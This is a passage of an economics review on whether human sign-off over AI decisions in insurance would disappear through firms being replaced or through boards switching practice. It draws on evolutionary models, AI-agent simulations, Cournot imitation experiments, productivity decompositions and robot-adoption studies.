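A trader who has lost 99% of her wealth can also keep betting the remaining 1% on the same terms, and may recover. An insurer that shrank that much would struggle to cover its fixed costs and would probably close. The survival index describes outcomes after an unlimited number of rounds, and few firms could stay open long enough for it to apply.

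The models also leave out traders copying each other. Blume and Easley set this aside partly because they think traders in busy financial markets may learn from each other much more slowly than they trade. They sharply criticize models that combine learning from others with market selection by adding replicator dynamics, which they suspect economists choose "simply because it is there". *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) still uses replicator dynamics, and finds that whether less than fully rational traders persist depends on how they and rational traders affect each other and on the difference in the frictions the two groups face.

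Blume and Easley's example of a slow market is housing in Ithaca, New York, where people may learn from each other faster than houses are sold. Home insurance is probably more like this housing market than a stock exchange, since many customers reconsider their insurer once a year at most.

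## Models and simulations that combine choice within firms with replacement of firms

Investors in the finance models rarely copy each other or drop a losing rule, but company boards do both, often because results have been poor. A realistic model therefore has to let firms change their practices while competition makes them grow or shrink.

### Firms that search when profits disappoint

*An evolutionary theory of economic change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) combines choice within firms with market selection among them. In its account, firms follow routines, which rest largely on unwritten know-how and are hard to copy exactly. A firm with poor results searches for a better routine, and what it finds depends partly on chance.

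In each period of these simulations, the firms' routines and sizes determine output, prices and profits. Profitable firms expand and unprofitable ones shrink. Firms that miss their profit target try a new routine or copy a better performer's, and keep it if it beats their old one.

Here is an insurance version with invented numbers. All insurers reinvest their profits. Those with human sign-off earn 12% a year if nobody delegates to AI, and one percentage point less for every tenth of the market that delegators hold. Delegators always earn five percentage points more than insurers with sign-off. Boards keep sign-off while their firms earn at least 8%. Below that, they search for alternatives and drop sign-off at a continuous rate of 20% a year.

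Suppose delegators start with 10% of the market. For 36 years no board changes anything, and delegators grow to 40%. The return with sign-off then falls below 8%, and within another eight years sign-off remains in 10% of the market. Its decline from 90% to 10% takes 43 years, compared with 88 under selection alone.

The Price equation would attribute 37 points of the 80-percentage-point decline to selection and 43 to boards changing their practice. But boards would not have changed their practice without selection. If firm sizes were fixed, delegators would stay at 10%, sign-off would keep earning 11%, and no board would search. A researcher with perfect records could therefore divide the decline correctly between the two processes and still mispredict the effect of a government blocking one of them.

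### Gradual and sudden loss of human work

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model which kinds of firm survive as AI improves. Their worked example has six coders and six writers. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding score and average writing score. Competence is 1.8 for a team of only coders and 5 for a team with equal numbers of coders and writers.

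Output per worker also depends on coordination, which determines how well a team works as it grows. If z is the members' average coordination, the best team size is 1.75/(1 − z) − 1. The specialists have a z of 0.75, so they work best in teams of six, where each produces 13.8 units. Firms can rent any number of copies of an AI system for 1 each, and people won't work for less than 1. The example also includes two human coordinators, but they are unemployed throughout both scenarios below.

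In the first scenario, AI coordination stays at 0.96 while AI skill at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. One firm in a small market employs both people and AI. It has 4.58 specialists at first (the model allows fractions), 2.39 when AI skill reaches 3.15, and none once it reaches about 3.30. The number of specialists falls continuously, but the scenario begins after AI has displaced the human-only firms in that market.

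In the second scenario, AI skill stays at 4 while coordination rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists have jobs at first, and near the threshold they work in human-only teams. By the paper's formula, an AI team with coordination of 0.84 produces 13.4 units per copy, 3% less than the human teams produce per person. At 0.86, it produces 14.1 units, 2% more. The two outputs are equal at 0.852, where specialist employment drops from twelve to zero.

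Imas and colleagues prove a more general result for a single type of worker. It depends on how the best output per member that a firm can reach varies with its share of human staff. If that curve bulges upwards, mixing people and AI beats keeping them in separate firms, and the human share changes smoothly as AI improves. If the curve sags, firms are either all human or all AI, and human employment can drop from full to zero when AI-only firms become cheaper. Better AI coordination can turn the first shape into the second, so human employment could decline slowly at first and then suddenly.

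The drop is sudden in terms of AI capability, but the model doesn't include how long it takes. Imas and colleagues calculate an equilibrium for each level of capability and compare them, so customers switch and firms open or close without delay. In a growth-based model, by contrast, if a 2% advantage let AI-only firms grow 2% faster each year, the share of human-only firms would take about 220 years to fall from 90% to 10%. If the growth gap started at zero and widened by two percentage points every year, the same fall would take 21 years. Firms that rent copies of an AI system may expand much faster than this, but they still have to win customers.

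The size of the drop also depends on the specialists all having the same lowest acceptable wage, which makes every human team unprofitable at the same point. A team whose members would work for 2% less could survive until AI coordination reached about 0.86. If the lowest acceptable wage varied widely among specialists, employment would fall over a range of AI capability.

The model doesn't track individual firms either. It records only which kinds of firm operate and on what scale, so a human-only firm closing while an AI-only firm opens looks the same as a human-only firm dismissing its staff and renting AI copies. Imas and colleagues describe the drop as displacement between firms, but it could equally result from boards choosing to switch to AI.

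Their definition of equilibrium also rules out the insurers' trap. An outsider can propose reorganising the whole industry, and the proposal succeeds if, after compensation, no worker or consumer is worse off. Every equilibrium therefore produces the largest possible total surplus. The model has no equivalent of uncaught errors that harm other firms, and its human workers write and code but do not approve anyone's decisions. The model is relevant to oversight mainly because an AI-only firm has no staff who could provide it.

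Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord (2026) implying that doubling the number of AI agents on a task raises output by roughly 40% to 60%. This corresponds to an AI coordination value between 0.48 and 0.68 in the model. At any value above 1, a single giant AI firm would take over a sufficiently large market. The threshold of 0.852 comes from an invented economy, so the gap between it and these values isn't a forecast. Imas and colleagues also point out that Ord's estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner.

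### AI strategists that stop exploring

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, assumes an industry in which every firm has already delegated its strategy to an AI agent. Each agent chooses from a huge but finite catalogue of business models. It predicts the results a fixed number of periods ahead, picks the option that looks best and updates its predictions. It observes results only for options it has tried.

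The paper proves that such a market eventually comes arbitrarily close to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent makes the best choice given its predictions. Those predictions are accurate for the choices the agent actually makes, but they can stay wrong forever for options it hasn't tried.

In the paper's example, two firms each earn 1,013 by restricting output. If one firm raised its output to a middle level, it would earn 1,125 and cut its rival's profit to 844. If both did so, each would earn 900. This game has the same structure as the insurers' original game, yet both AI agents restrict output. They initially estimate earnings of 837 from restricting output and 778 from the middle level. Restricting output then earns more than estimated, so neither agent tries the middle level.

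Restraint survives here without threats or an agreement, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium of the one-period game. Two insurers' AI agents might likewise keep human sign-off because neither had learned that dropping it would be more profitable. They might also continue delegating after sign-off had become more profitable.

A human manager can restart the search by adding a new business model to the catalogue. The market then goes through another period of learning and settles again. But a manager whose firm is doing well may prefer not to add a model, because she would risk retaliation and lose profits while the agents relearn.

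Suppose her search for a new model has a 50% chance of success, relearning takes two years, her discount factor is 0.9, and a successful model would save 50 a year. She thinks there is an 80% chance that rivals will go back to restricting output afterwards. Her expected gain is about 122 by the paper's formula. If search and retaliation cost 20 and her current position is worth 1,000, the total cost is 115, so she searches. If her position is worth 1,200, the total cost rises to 134 and she doesn't search.

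The formula probably understates her reluctance. The text describes the bad outcome as fierce competition with profits close to zero, but the formula subtracts only the value of the expected saving from her current position.

The special role for humans rests on the assumption that only people can recognise that something is missing from the catalogue. Part of the paper's evidence for this is a 2023 finding, now out of date, that AI systems did much worse than humans on abstract puzzles devised by François Chollet. The ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, reported a score of 97.5% on the first version of that test. However, the paper acknowledges that the human advantage may be temporary, and solving puzzles is different from noticing a missing business model.

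No firm enters or leaves this market. The paper suggests that newcomers with unfamiliar business models might disrupt the equilibrium, but leaves that question to future research. If that is right, replacing firms could restart a search that the incumbents' managers had no incentive to resume.

### From AI races to populations of AI assistants

Other models rely on imitation. In *To Regulate or Not*, Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020) model teams racing to dominate a field through AI. Each team either takes safety precautions, which slow it down, or skips them and risks a setback. Teams tend to copy those that earn more. When a team can win the race quickly, skipping precautions tends to spread, sometimes at society's expense. Under some conditions, especially in longer races, society would gain from more risk-taking, so strict rules for every race could do harm. Later models by members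 of the group added rewards and punishments, voluntary safety commitments, and networks that limit who copies whom.

The strategies in these race models are simple rules written by the researchers. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, instead had language models write them. They told Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to serve either the group's interests or their own. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into code. The study produced 9,216 such programs for three games of 20 rounds each:

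- in the public goods game, players choose whether to pay into a pot, which doubles and is then shared equally;
- in the collective risk game, at least half the group must contribute to avert a disaster;
- in the common resource game, players harvest a stock that can run out.

The simulation has 512 users, each with an AI assistant that plays on their behalf in groups of 4 or 64. After each generation, every user looks at one other user at random and copies that user's choice of model and instruction with probability

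1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

Here Δ is how much better the other user did, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1, and β is the strength of selection. With β set to 1, a user copies an equally successful peer 50% of the time, a peer who did better by the largest possible difference 73% of the time, and one who did worse by that much 27% of the time. Users also occasionally switch model or instruction at random.

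The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 runs. Welfare of 0% means the worst possible total payoff, and 100% means the best.

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

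Group size matters partly because a contributor to the public goods game gets back half of each contribution in a group of 4, but only 3% in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point to chance. If half of all users are group-minded, one in 16 groups of 4 consists entirely of them and may do very well, which encourages others to copy them. A group of 64 will practically never be so uniform.

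The instruction predicts behaviour only imperfectly. In the common resource game with groups of 4, Gemini strategies written under the selfish instruction make up 41% of the population, yet welfare is 91%.

Users in this simulation have already delegated, since they don't approve individual moves. They can change their assistant or its instructions, but they can't go back to making the decisions themselves, and none of them leaves the population. The results therefore concern how selfish instructions spread by imitation after delegation. Willis and colleagues caution that their model leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and doesn't predict how fast any real population would change.

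### How the updating rule affects the result

Willis and colleagues found that their results were sensitive to the strength of selection, although larger groups remained at greater risk of poor outcomes. Whom users compare themselves with may matter even more. In any round of the public goods game, a player who keeps the money earns 1 more than each contributor in the same group. But in a group of four, players earn 2 each if they all contribute and only 1 each if they all keep their money. Users who look at other groups can therefore discover that cooperative groups do better, while those who look only at their own group will always see the least generous members ahead. If everyone compared themselves only with members of their own group, cooperation would probably collapse even in groups of 4.

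In the insurance simulation, a board that looks only at competitors in its own market always sees firms that delegate earning five percentage points more than firms that keep sign-off. It may miss that insurers earn 12% in markets where every firm keeps sign-off and only 7% in markets where every firm delegates.

The insurance simulation is also sensitive to the return at which boards begin to search for alternatives to sign-off.

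| Boards search when their return falls below | Years for sign-off to fall from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|
| 12% | 10 |
| 10% | 25 |
| 8% | 43 |
| 6% | 58 |
| No search at any return | 88 |

Every row has the same technology, growth gap and starting shares. Only the boards' tolerance for low profits differs, and it changes the time by a factor of nine. A simulation can show that a given tolerance is enough to produce a fast or slow decline, but determining which tolerance is realistic requires evidence on how people respond to disappointing results.

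## Experiments on delegating, best-responding and imitating

Economists have tested in the laboratory how people respond when their rivals earn more than they do. Participants act as firms selling the same product. Each chooses how much to sell and earns money according to their profits. These Cournot markets are useful here because best replies and imitation lead to different outputs.

### Seeing what rivals earn

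Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, put participants in groups of four for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus the group's total output, and each unit cost 1 to produce. If all four choose best replies, total output settles at 79.2 and the price at 20.8. If they copy whoever earned most in the last round, total output rises to 99 and the price falls to 1, the unit cost. Their joint profit would be highest at a total output of 49.5.

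Six groups played under each of five conditions, which differed in what participants knew.

| What participants knew | Average total output, rounds 6–40 |
|---|---|
| Demand, costs and rivals' combined output | 84.3 |
| Demand, costs and each rival's output and profit | 90.7 |
| Only their own results | 102.1 |
| Each rival's output and profit, and that conditions were constant and the same for all | 105.1 |
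| Each rival's output and profit, but nothing about the market | 146.7 |

Participants in the first two rows knew the market equally well and could work out a best reply. Showing them what each rival sold and earned raised output from 84.3 to 90.7, which at those averages cuts the group's profit by 39%. Knowing more about the market lowered output. The figure in the last row is harder to use because Huck and colleagues suspect that some of these participants, who lost money in all but a few rounds, didn't understand the situation.

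Copying has this effect because everyone sells at the same price, so as long as the price is above cost, whoever sells most earns most. Suppose all four participants sell 19.8 units and earn 392 each. If one of them raises output to 24.75, her profit falls to 368, but each rival's falls to 294. If she compares this with her earlier profit, she will go back to 19.8. But her rivals see that she now earns more than they do, and if they all copy her, nobody earns anything. Similarly, in the insurers' game with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, a lone delegator scores more than its rival, which tempts the rival to copy it.

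Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, considered participants who imitate an "exemplary" firm as well as those who copy the highest earner. The exemplary firm is the one whose output would be best for the group if everybody chose it. In theory, following it leads to collusion, copying the highest earner leads to competition, and forming beliefs about rivals leads to the Nash equilibrium. The experimenters gave groups of three sellers different information to encourage each of these rules, and the outcomes largely matched the predictions.

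*Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly markets?* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1998) found that seeing rivals' actions and profits made competition fiercer when firms chose quantities, but had no significant effect when they chose prices. Insurers set prices, so publishing their profits may not make competition fiercer.

### Copying a rival or copying a counterpart

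In the previous section's models, it matters whom people compare themselves with. *Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2003) tested this with 162 participants over 60 rounds. Participants formed populations of nine, with three people in each of three roles. In every round, the computer split each population into three new markets with one person from each role. Participants chose among outputs of 20, 23, 30, 36 and 40 without knowing how these determined their profits. If all three people in a market choose the same output, 20 gives them the highest joint profit, 30 is the Nash equilibrium, and 40 lowers the price to zero, which is also the cost.

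After each round, some participants saw what their two direct rivals had chosen and earned. Others saw this only for their counterparts, the people with the same role in the other two markets. A third group saw it for both rivals and counterparts.

If everyone sells 30, everyone earns 900. A participant who switches to 40 earns 800, and her two rivals drop to 600. The rivals see that she earns more than they do and may copy her. Her counterparts in other markets still earn 900, so they have no reason to copy her.

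| Participants saw | Average output | Output in simulations of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rivals | 33.0 | 37.7 |
| Both | 31.7 | 33.6 |
| Counterparts in other markets | 30.3 | 30.3 |

The simulated players copied the most successful person they could see in 80% of their choices and otherwise chose at random. The conditions ranked in the same order with real participants, and the differences between them were statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations.

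The last row is weak evidence for the Nash equilibrium, even though it appears to support it. Choosing at random among the five outputs would give an average of 29.8, almost the same as that of participants who saw only their counterparts, and a typical participant's choices varied nearly as much as random ones. In a questionnaire afterwards, 17 of the 54 participants in this condition described their choices in ways that Apesteguia and colleagues classified as random.

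Individual choices give better evidence of copying. Participants who saw only their direct rivals made choices that matched the rule "copy the highest earner" 59% of the time, compared with 48% for those who saw only their counterparts and about 35% for simulated random play. About one in ten participants matched the rule more than 80% of the time. Participants who switched actions were more likely to switch to the most successful one when the gap between the best payoff they saw and their own was larger. This resembles the copying rule that produces replicator dynamics.

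Of the 54 participants who saw their direct rivals, 39 said that those rivals' results had influenced them. Only eight gave answers suggesting that they had guessed how the payoffs worked.

People copied direct rivals more than counterparts. This is odd because the experimenters had not told them that all three roles had the same payoffs, so a counterpart's results should have been the better guide. Apesteguia and colleagues have no theory that explains this, but they conjecture that copying a successful direct competitor is especially appealing because it stops the imitator from falling behind.

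If boards are similar, they will watch the insurer that is taking their customers more closely than a comparable insurer abroad. Comparing themselves with that rival, rather than with the one abroad, favours delegation, as in the insurance simulation.

### How long it takes to stop copying

Forty or sixty rounds may be too few for people to discover that copying hurts them. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, extended the game to 1,200 four-second rounds in markets with two or three sellers. Participants didn't know the payoff function but saw everyone's output and profit. As in the shorter experiments, the markets became highly competitive within 50 rounds. Output began to fall after about 100 rounds and eventually dropped far below the Nash level.

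Participants reached this outcome by gradually ceasing to copy the highest earner and moving towards the average output of their rivals instead. They never learned to work out best replies. When sellers behave this way, one who cuts output soon leads the others to cut theirs, and one who raises it loses her advantage within a few rounds. This has a similar effect to the threats that sustain sign-off in the repeated insurers' game, but nobody has to calculate the value of a threat.

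Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion – A Comment*, repeated the experiment with two and four sellers, using the same demand and costs as the 1999 study. They ran six markets of each size.

| Output per firm | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Price equals cost | 49.5 | 24.8 |
| Nash equilibrium | 33.0 | 19.8 |
| Highest joint profit | 24.8 | 12.4 |
| Observed, rounds 1–50 | 37.2 | 29.1 |
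| Observed, rounds 801–1,200 | 29.3 | 22.2 |

Three of the six pairs sustained the output that maximised their joint profit, while the other three settled near the Nash equilibrium. None of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive. Three stayed close to the output at which price equals cost, and the overall decline in output stopped after about 600 rounds. The sample is small, with six markets of each size, but the results fit earlier experiments in which four firms were usually enough to prevent collusion.

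This is not very encouraging for the ten insurers. If a round corresponds to a quarterly report, 100 rounds take 25 years. Participants could also undo a mistake with a click, whereas an insurer would have to find and train new adjusters. The participants learned to limit output, which raised their profits at the expense of imaginary customers. An agreement to keep sign-off might be good for customers, but it would need the same kind of restraint from the firms, and participants in the four-firm markets did not achieve it.

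### Choosing an agent instead of an output

Participants in these markets all made their own decisions. A study of delegation must also test whether people would hand a decision over, and whether they would tell an agent to do what they would have done themselves. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) list whether delegating to AI agents makes people more or less cooperative and honest as a research question. They propose simulations, along with laboratory and online experiments in which people and AI agents interact repeatedly.

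They also describe experiments that mixed people with very simple agents. A few bots that behaved partly at random helped people coordinate in a network, and players who always cooperated could stabilise cooperation among more selfish ones. So an agent doesn't need to be clever to change how a group behaves. But the researchers decided where to put these agents and how they would act, whereas a firm chooses an agent for its own benefit and may well not choose one that always cooperates.

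An experimenter would learn little about how people decide by watching them play the original insurers' game, because calculation and copying both favour delegation there. The version with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1 is more useful, because only participants who copy a direct rival would drop sign-off. Showing different participants different rivals, as Apesteguia and colleagues did, would separate the two kinds of copying.

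The theory of strategic delegation also predicts that people will choose an aggressive agent if rivals can see it and can't expect it to back down. This is profitable only if rivals cut their own output. Two cases in the 1999 experiment suggest that they sometimes do. In a group that knew demand and costs, one participant repeatedly raised her output to the maximum of 100. The others cut back, and she then made almost as much as a monopolist. A participant in another group sold 99 or 100 units in 18 of the last 20 rounds. Two rivals responded by selling nothing for the last 17 rounds, but with that much output the price was close to zero, so the aggressive seller lost money too.

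An AI agent could keep up such a threat where a person might give in. The second participant's case shows why an owner might want to be able to switch the agent off, but that option would make the threat less believable. Two people are not much evidence, and Huck and colleagues excluded the second group from their analysis as an outlier. A proper test would let participants lock in an agent for several rounds and show it to rivals in some sessions but not in others. If participants chose equally aggressive agents when rivals could not see them, commitment would not explain the choice.

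### Players who cannot go bankrupt

These results may not apply to company boards, because the participants were students playing for small sums, whereas a board could lose its company. Participants in the 2003 study earned about €15 for 70 minutes. In the 1999 study the average payment was about DM 25, although a participant whose group had played the Nash equilibrium throughout would have earned about DM 43. People therefore kept making choices that cost them real money, though only small amounts. Larger stakes might make them think harder, but a board deciding about AI also has a much harder problem than choosing one of five outputs, and its members may reasonably give more weight to what competitors do.

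A more serious limitation is that participants could not go bankrupt. Those who lost money round after round stayed in the market, and the two who had stopped selling could have returned at any time. If every participant counts equally, the selection term in the Price equation is zero by design. These experiments can therefore show participants choosing and copying, but not being replaced.

Adding bankruptcy wouldn't fully solve this. Under pure selection nobody changes practice, so an experimenter would have to fix each participant's output and remove those who earned least. The result would follow from the payoff table, and a computer could calculate it without participants. People would be worth including only to find out how the risk of bankruptcy affects their decisions. It might make them copy more, take larger gambles, or work out the payoffs more carefully.

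Bankruptcy could also cut learning short. In the four-firm markets of Oechssler and colleagues, average profit per firm was 123 a round over the first 400 rounds and 205 over the next 400. If each firm had also paid fixed costs of 150 a round, the average firm would have lost money over the first period and made a profit over the second. It would have needed enough reserves to survive the first period, and the participants who learned restraint best would not necessarily have had the most money left.

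## Firm data: do practices spread by replacement or by adoption?

Real firms can go bankrupt, unlike the participants in the laboratory markets. Statistical agencies record firms' sales, staff and closures, sometimes over decades, but seldom record how firms make decisions. Economists have therefore used these records mainly to study productivity, meaning how much a firm produces from its staff, equipment and materials. They ask how much of an industry's productivity growth comes from firms improving and how much from better firms taking over from worse ones, which is much like the question about sign-off.

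### Splitting a rise in productivity

Suppose two insurers share a market, and productivity is the number of claims each employee settles in a month.

| | Share of staff, before | Claims per employee, before | Share of staff, after | Claims per employee, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Insurer A** | 60% | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| **Insurer B** | 40% | 120 | 50% | 140 |

The industry average rises from 108 to 120 claims. Eight of the 12 extra claims come from B's improvement at its original size (40% of 20). Two come from staff moving to B, which was already more productive. The last two come from B growing while it improved (10% of 20).

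Economists call these the within, between and cross terms. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, write the change for firms that stay in business as

Σs₀Δp + Σ(p₀ − P₀)Δs + ΣΔpΔs,

where s is a firm's share, p its productivity and P the industry average. A zero marks the starting value and Δ the change. New firms raise the average if they are more productive than the industry was at the start, and closures raise it if the firms that close were less productive. If A had closed and a newcomer had taken over its 60% at 130 claims per employee, with B unchanged, the average would have risen to 126, all of it through entry and exit.

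The cross term reflects both improvement and growth. A second method removes it by using each firm's average share over the period, which here assigns nine claims to improvement and three to reallocation. Foster and colleagues find the first method easier to interpret, but the second is less sensitive to errors in the data.

The Price equation has the same two-part logic, with the presence of sign-off in place of productivity.

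### Factories and repair shops

Foster and colleagues applied both methods to US census records of manufacturing plants. Between 1977 and 1987, multifactor productivity (output relative to labour, capital and materials combined) rose by 10.2%. With average shares, 65% of the rise came from improvement within plants, 10% from reallocation between continuing plants and 25% from entry and exit. With starting shares, 48% came from improvement within plants and 34% from the cross term. The contribution from entry and exit was nearly the same under both methods.

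The mix differs a good deal over shorter periods and in other industries. All the figures use average shares. The last row measures output per worker, because the records for repair shops contain less detail.

| Industry and period | Total growth | Within | Between | Entry and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 1977–82 | 2.7% | 49% | 26% | 25% |
| Manufacturing, 1982–87 | 7.3% | 78% | 8% | 14% |
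| Manufacturing, 1987–92 | 3.3% | 49% | 17% | 34% |
| Vehicle repair, 1987–92 | 2.4% | −51% | 42% | 109% |

In manufacturing, reallocation contributed more when the economy was weak. Among repair shops, entry and exit accounted for more than the whole productivity gain, because the shops that stayed open became slightly less productive on balance. Shops that closed had been 16% less productive than the survivors, and new shops were 7% less productive than the survivors, so the industry improved mostly because its least productive shops closed. Foster and colleagues call the repair results exploratory because few people had used those records before.

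These records track plants and shops, but the argument about oversight concerns firms. If a company closes an old factory and opens a modern one, the table counts an exit and an entry, even though the company survived and its board chose the change. The last column therefore probably overstates how much firms replaced each other.

Incumbents can change a lot even when newcomers threaten them, as they did in steel. Small "mini-mills" were displacing large integrated steelworks in the 1970s and 1980s, and many older plants retooled. The average steelworker's plant had 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. Output per hour in the industry rose by about 30% between 1977 and 1987, and Foster and colleagues attribute 93% of that rise to improvement within plants, weighting plants by their starting shares. Plants that modernised often shrank at the same time, so a researcher who measured success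 by employment could wrongly conclude that they had failed.

### Recent decompositions

The choice of method can reverse the sign of the within term. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2017), in *Declining Dynamism, Allocative Efficiency, and the Productivity Slowdown*, studied nearly the whole US private non-farm economy in three periods between 1997 and 2013. Average productivity within surviving firms fell in all three periods when they counted every firm equally, but rose in all three when they weighted firms by employment. Under equal weighting, movement of workers towards more productive firms supplied most of the growth.

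The two averages differ because small firms did worse than large ones. About 90% of US firms have fewer than 20 workers, but together they employ only about a tenth of the workforce, so they dominate the first average and barely affect the second. The weighted average is more relevant for the insurers, because the number of claims reviewed by a person matters more than the number of firms that employ a reviewer.

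Results from Europe vary too. *Productivity and Reallocation* (Linarello and Petrella, 2016) examines every active Italian firm between 2005 and 2013. The concentration of workers at more productive firms accounted for 35% of Italy's productivity in 2005, and this contribution rose by almost 7 percentage points by 2013. *Business Dynamics and Productivity Growth in the Netherlands* covers nearly all Dutch corporations from 2006 to 2016. Start-ups and closures raised productivity in services, but in manufacturing they contributed little or lowered it, and incumbents drove the growth.

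An insurer needs a licence, a large reserve of capital and customers who trust it to pay, so starting one is harder than opening a garage. Replacement may therefore not matter more in insurance than in factories, even though insurance, like car repair, is a service.

### How hard markets are on unproductive firms

Large differences in productivity between firms last, which they could not do if markets quickly removed unproductive firms. Foster and colleagues' review finds that plants near the top or bottom of their industry in productivity tend to stay there for years. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics reported in December 2025 that workers at firms in the 90th percentile of productivity produced 3.5 times as much as those at the median firm in 2023. The ratio averaged 2.9 before the 2008 financial crisis. Part of this gap reflects differences between industries, since an oil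 company typically produces more per worker than a café.

Plants that become more productive don't reliably grow either. Among the US manufacturing plants that Foster and colleagues followed from 1977 to 1987, the correlation between growth in multifactor productivity and growth in output was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in output growth. Errors in measuring output probably inflate this correlation. Productivity growth was almost uncorrelated with employment growth.

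The link has also weakened in the US. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, find that firms' hiring has responded less to their productivity since 2000. Among young high-tech firms, the response fell to between half and two-thirds of its 1990s peak. Productivity differences between firms did not narrow, so they infer that growing and shrinking became harder or more costly. In Europe, CompNet's *Firm Productivity Report* (2025) finds that firms expand after good shocks more readily than they shrink after bad ones. An insurer that falls behind may therefore keep most of its staff, including its adjusters, for some time.

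The best evidence that selection matters comes from plant closures. Many studies find that unproductive plants are more likely to close, even after allowing for size and age. In Foster and colleagues' data, plants that closed between 1977 and 1987 had produced 17% less per hour of work than those that survived. The difference is only 4% when the comparison includes capital and materials, so many plants that closed must have been about as efficient as many that stayed open.

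One likely reason is that a firm's survival depends on profit, which depends on prices as well as efficiency. An inefficient insurer with loyal customers can charge higher premiums and use the money to pay its adjusters. The usual data don't separate high prices from high efficiency. For example, Foster and colleagues convert sales into quantities with one price index for a whole industry, so a plant that charges more than its rivals looks more productive than it is. They acknowledge that most of the research neglects such price differences.

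### A ceiling on replacement

Job flows give a rough idea of how fast replacement could work. In British finance and insurance, ONS figures for 2024 show that closing and shrinking firms shed 6.4% of the industry's jobs, while new and growing firms added 12.3%. Closures caused only a quarter of those losses.

If every lost job were at a firm with human sign-off and every new job at a firm that delegates to AI, current rates of turnover would take firms with sign-off from 90% of the industry's jobs to 10% in nine years. That is about as fast as in the earlier calculation with a 50% growth gap. Actual replacement at these rates would take far longer, because most of the reasons firms gain and lose staff have nothing to do with how they use AI.

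The ceiling could rise, because an insurer that delegates to AI needs few employees and so could win customers much faster than it hires. But British job turnover has been falling, and in 2024 it was lower in every industry than in 2001.

### Robots in French factories

Industrial robots are the closest well-documented precedent for AI, because researchers can observe which firms bought them and what happened to their rivals. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) used government surveys, customs data and tax files to identify 598 firms that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, out of 55,390 French manufacturing firms. They compared changes at adopters with changes at other firms, and also examined overall employment.

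Large firms were far more likely to adopt robots. According to the online appendix by Acemoglu and colleagues, 12 of the 21 firms with more than 5,000 workers bought them, compared with 1.9% of firms with 10 to 250 workers and 0.1% of those with ten or fewer. About one firm in 90 adopted robots, but those firms employed a fifth of manufacturing workers.

Adopters became more productive and spent a smaller share of their income on wages. They also increased hours worked, by 10.9% according to an article about the study on the robotics site Robohub. But the article reports that a 20-percentage-point increase in robot use went with a 3.2% fall in employment across the industry. The adopters had expanded at their competitors' expense.

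These numbers allow a rough comparison of adoption with replacement if we assume that none of the 598 firms had robots before 2010. In that case, their purchases raised the share of manufacturing employment in firms with robots by about 20 percentage points. If adopters grew by 10.9% while total employment fell by 3.2%, other firms must have lost about 7% of their jobs, which raises the adopters' share from roughly 20% to 23%. Over these five years, decisions to buy robots therefore contributed about seven times as much to their spread as the growth of the adopters did.

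The implied growth gap is about 3.5% a year. The displacement formula implies that firms without robots would need about 127 years to fall from 90% of employment to 10%. The gap in sales was probably wider than the gap in hours, because robots let each worker produce more. Even with a gap twice as large, the decline would take more than 60 years.

### Whether better firms simply adopt first

The French adopters might have grown even without robots. A company with good managers and plenty of orders has more money for machines and more use for them. The two versions of the French study's abstract differ slightly on causation. Acemoglu and colleagues write in the working paper that the overall "impact" of robots on industry employment is negative, but in the published version they describe a negative "association".

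Longer records help because they show how firms were doing before they adopted. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) follows Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and finds strong evidence that firms already performing better were more likely to adopt robots. It then estimates how adopters fared relative to non-adopters. According to a summary by the US think tank ITIF, *Spanish manufacturing firms increased their overall employment by 10 percent* (2019), adopters had 10% more employees four years later. An earlier version of *Robots and Firms* (2019) also reports substantial job losses at firms without robots, with workers moving to the firms that had them.

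In Spain, better firms seem to have adopted first and then pulled further ahead. Older US evidence points more towards better firms adopting first than towards adopters pulling ahead afterwards. Foster and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which plants with advanced technology were more productive, but adopting it was only weakly related to later changes in productivity.

Koch and colleagues describe their evidence as causal, and following the same firms for 27 years does rule out some alternative explanations. But the firms chose whether to buy robots instead of being assigned them at random. A firm that expects a large contract may buy robots and hire staff in the same year, and the contract wouldn't show up in its past results.

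This uncertainty matters little for the speed of replacement. Suppose the French adopters would have grown by 6% anyway, so that robots caused less than half of their 10.9% growth. Firms without robots would still have lost the same share of the industry, because selection depends on the correlation between robot use and growth, whatever causes it. The cause does matter to a government that wants to slow replacement, because a tax on robots would remove only the growth that robots cause.

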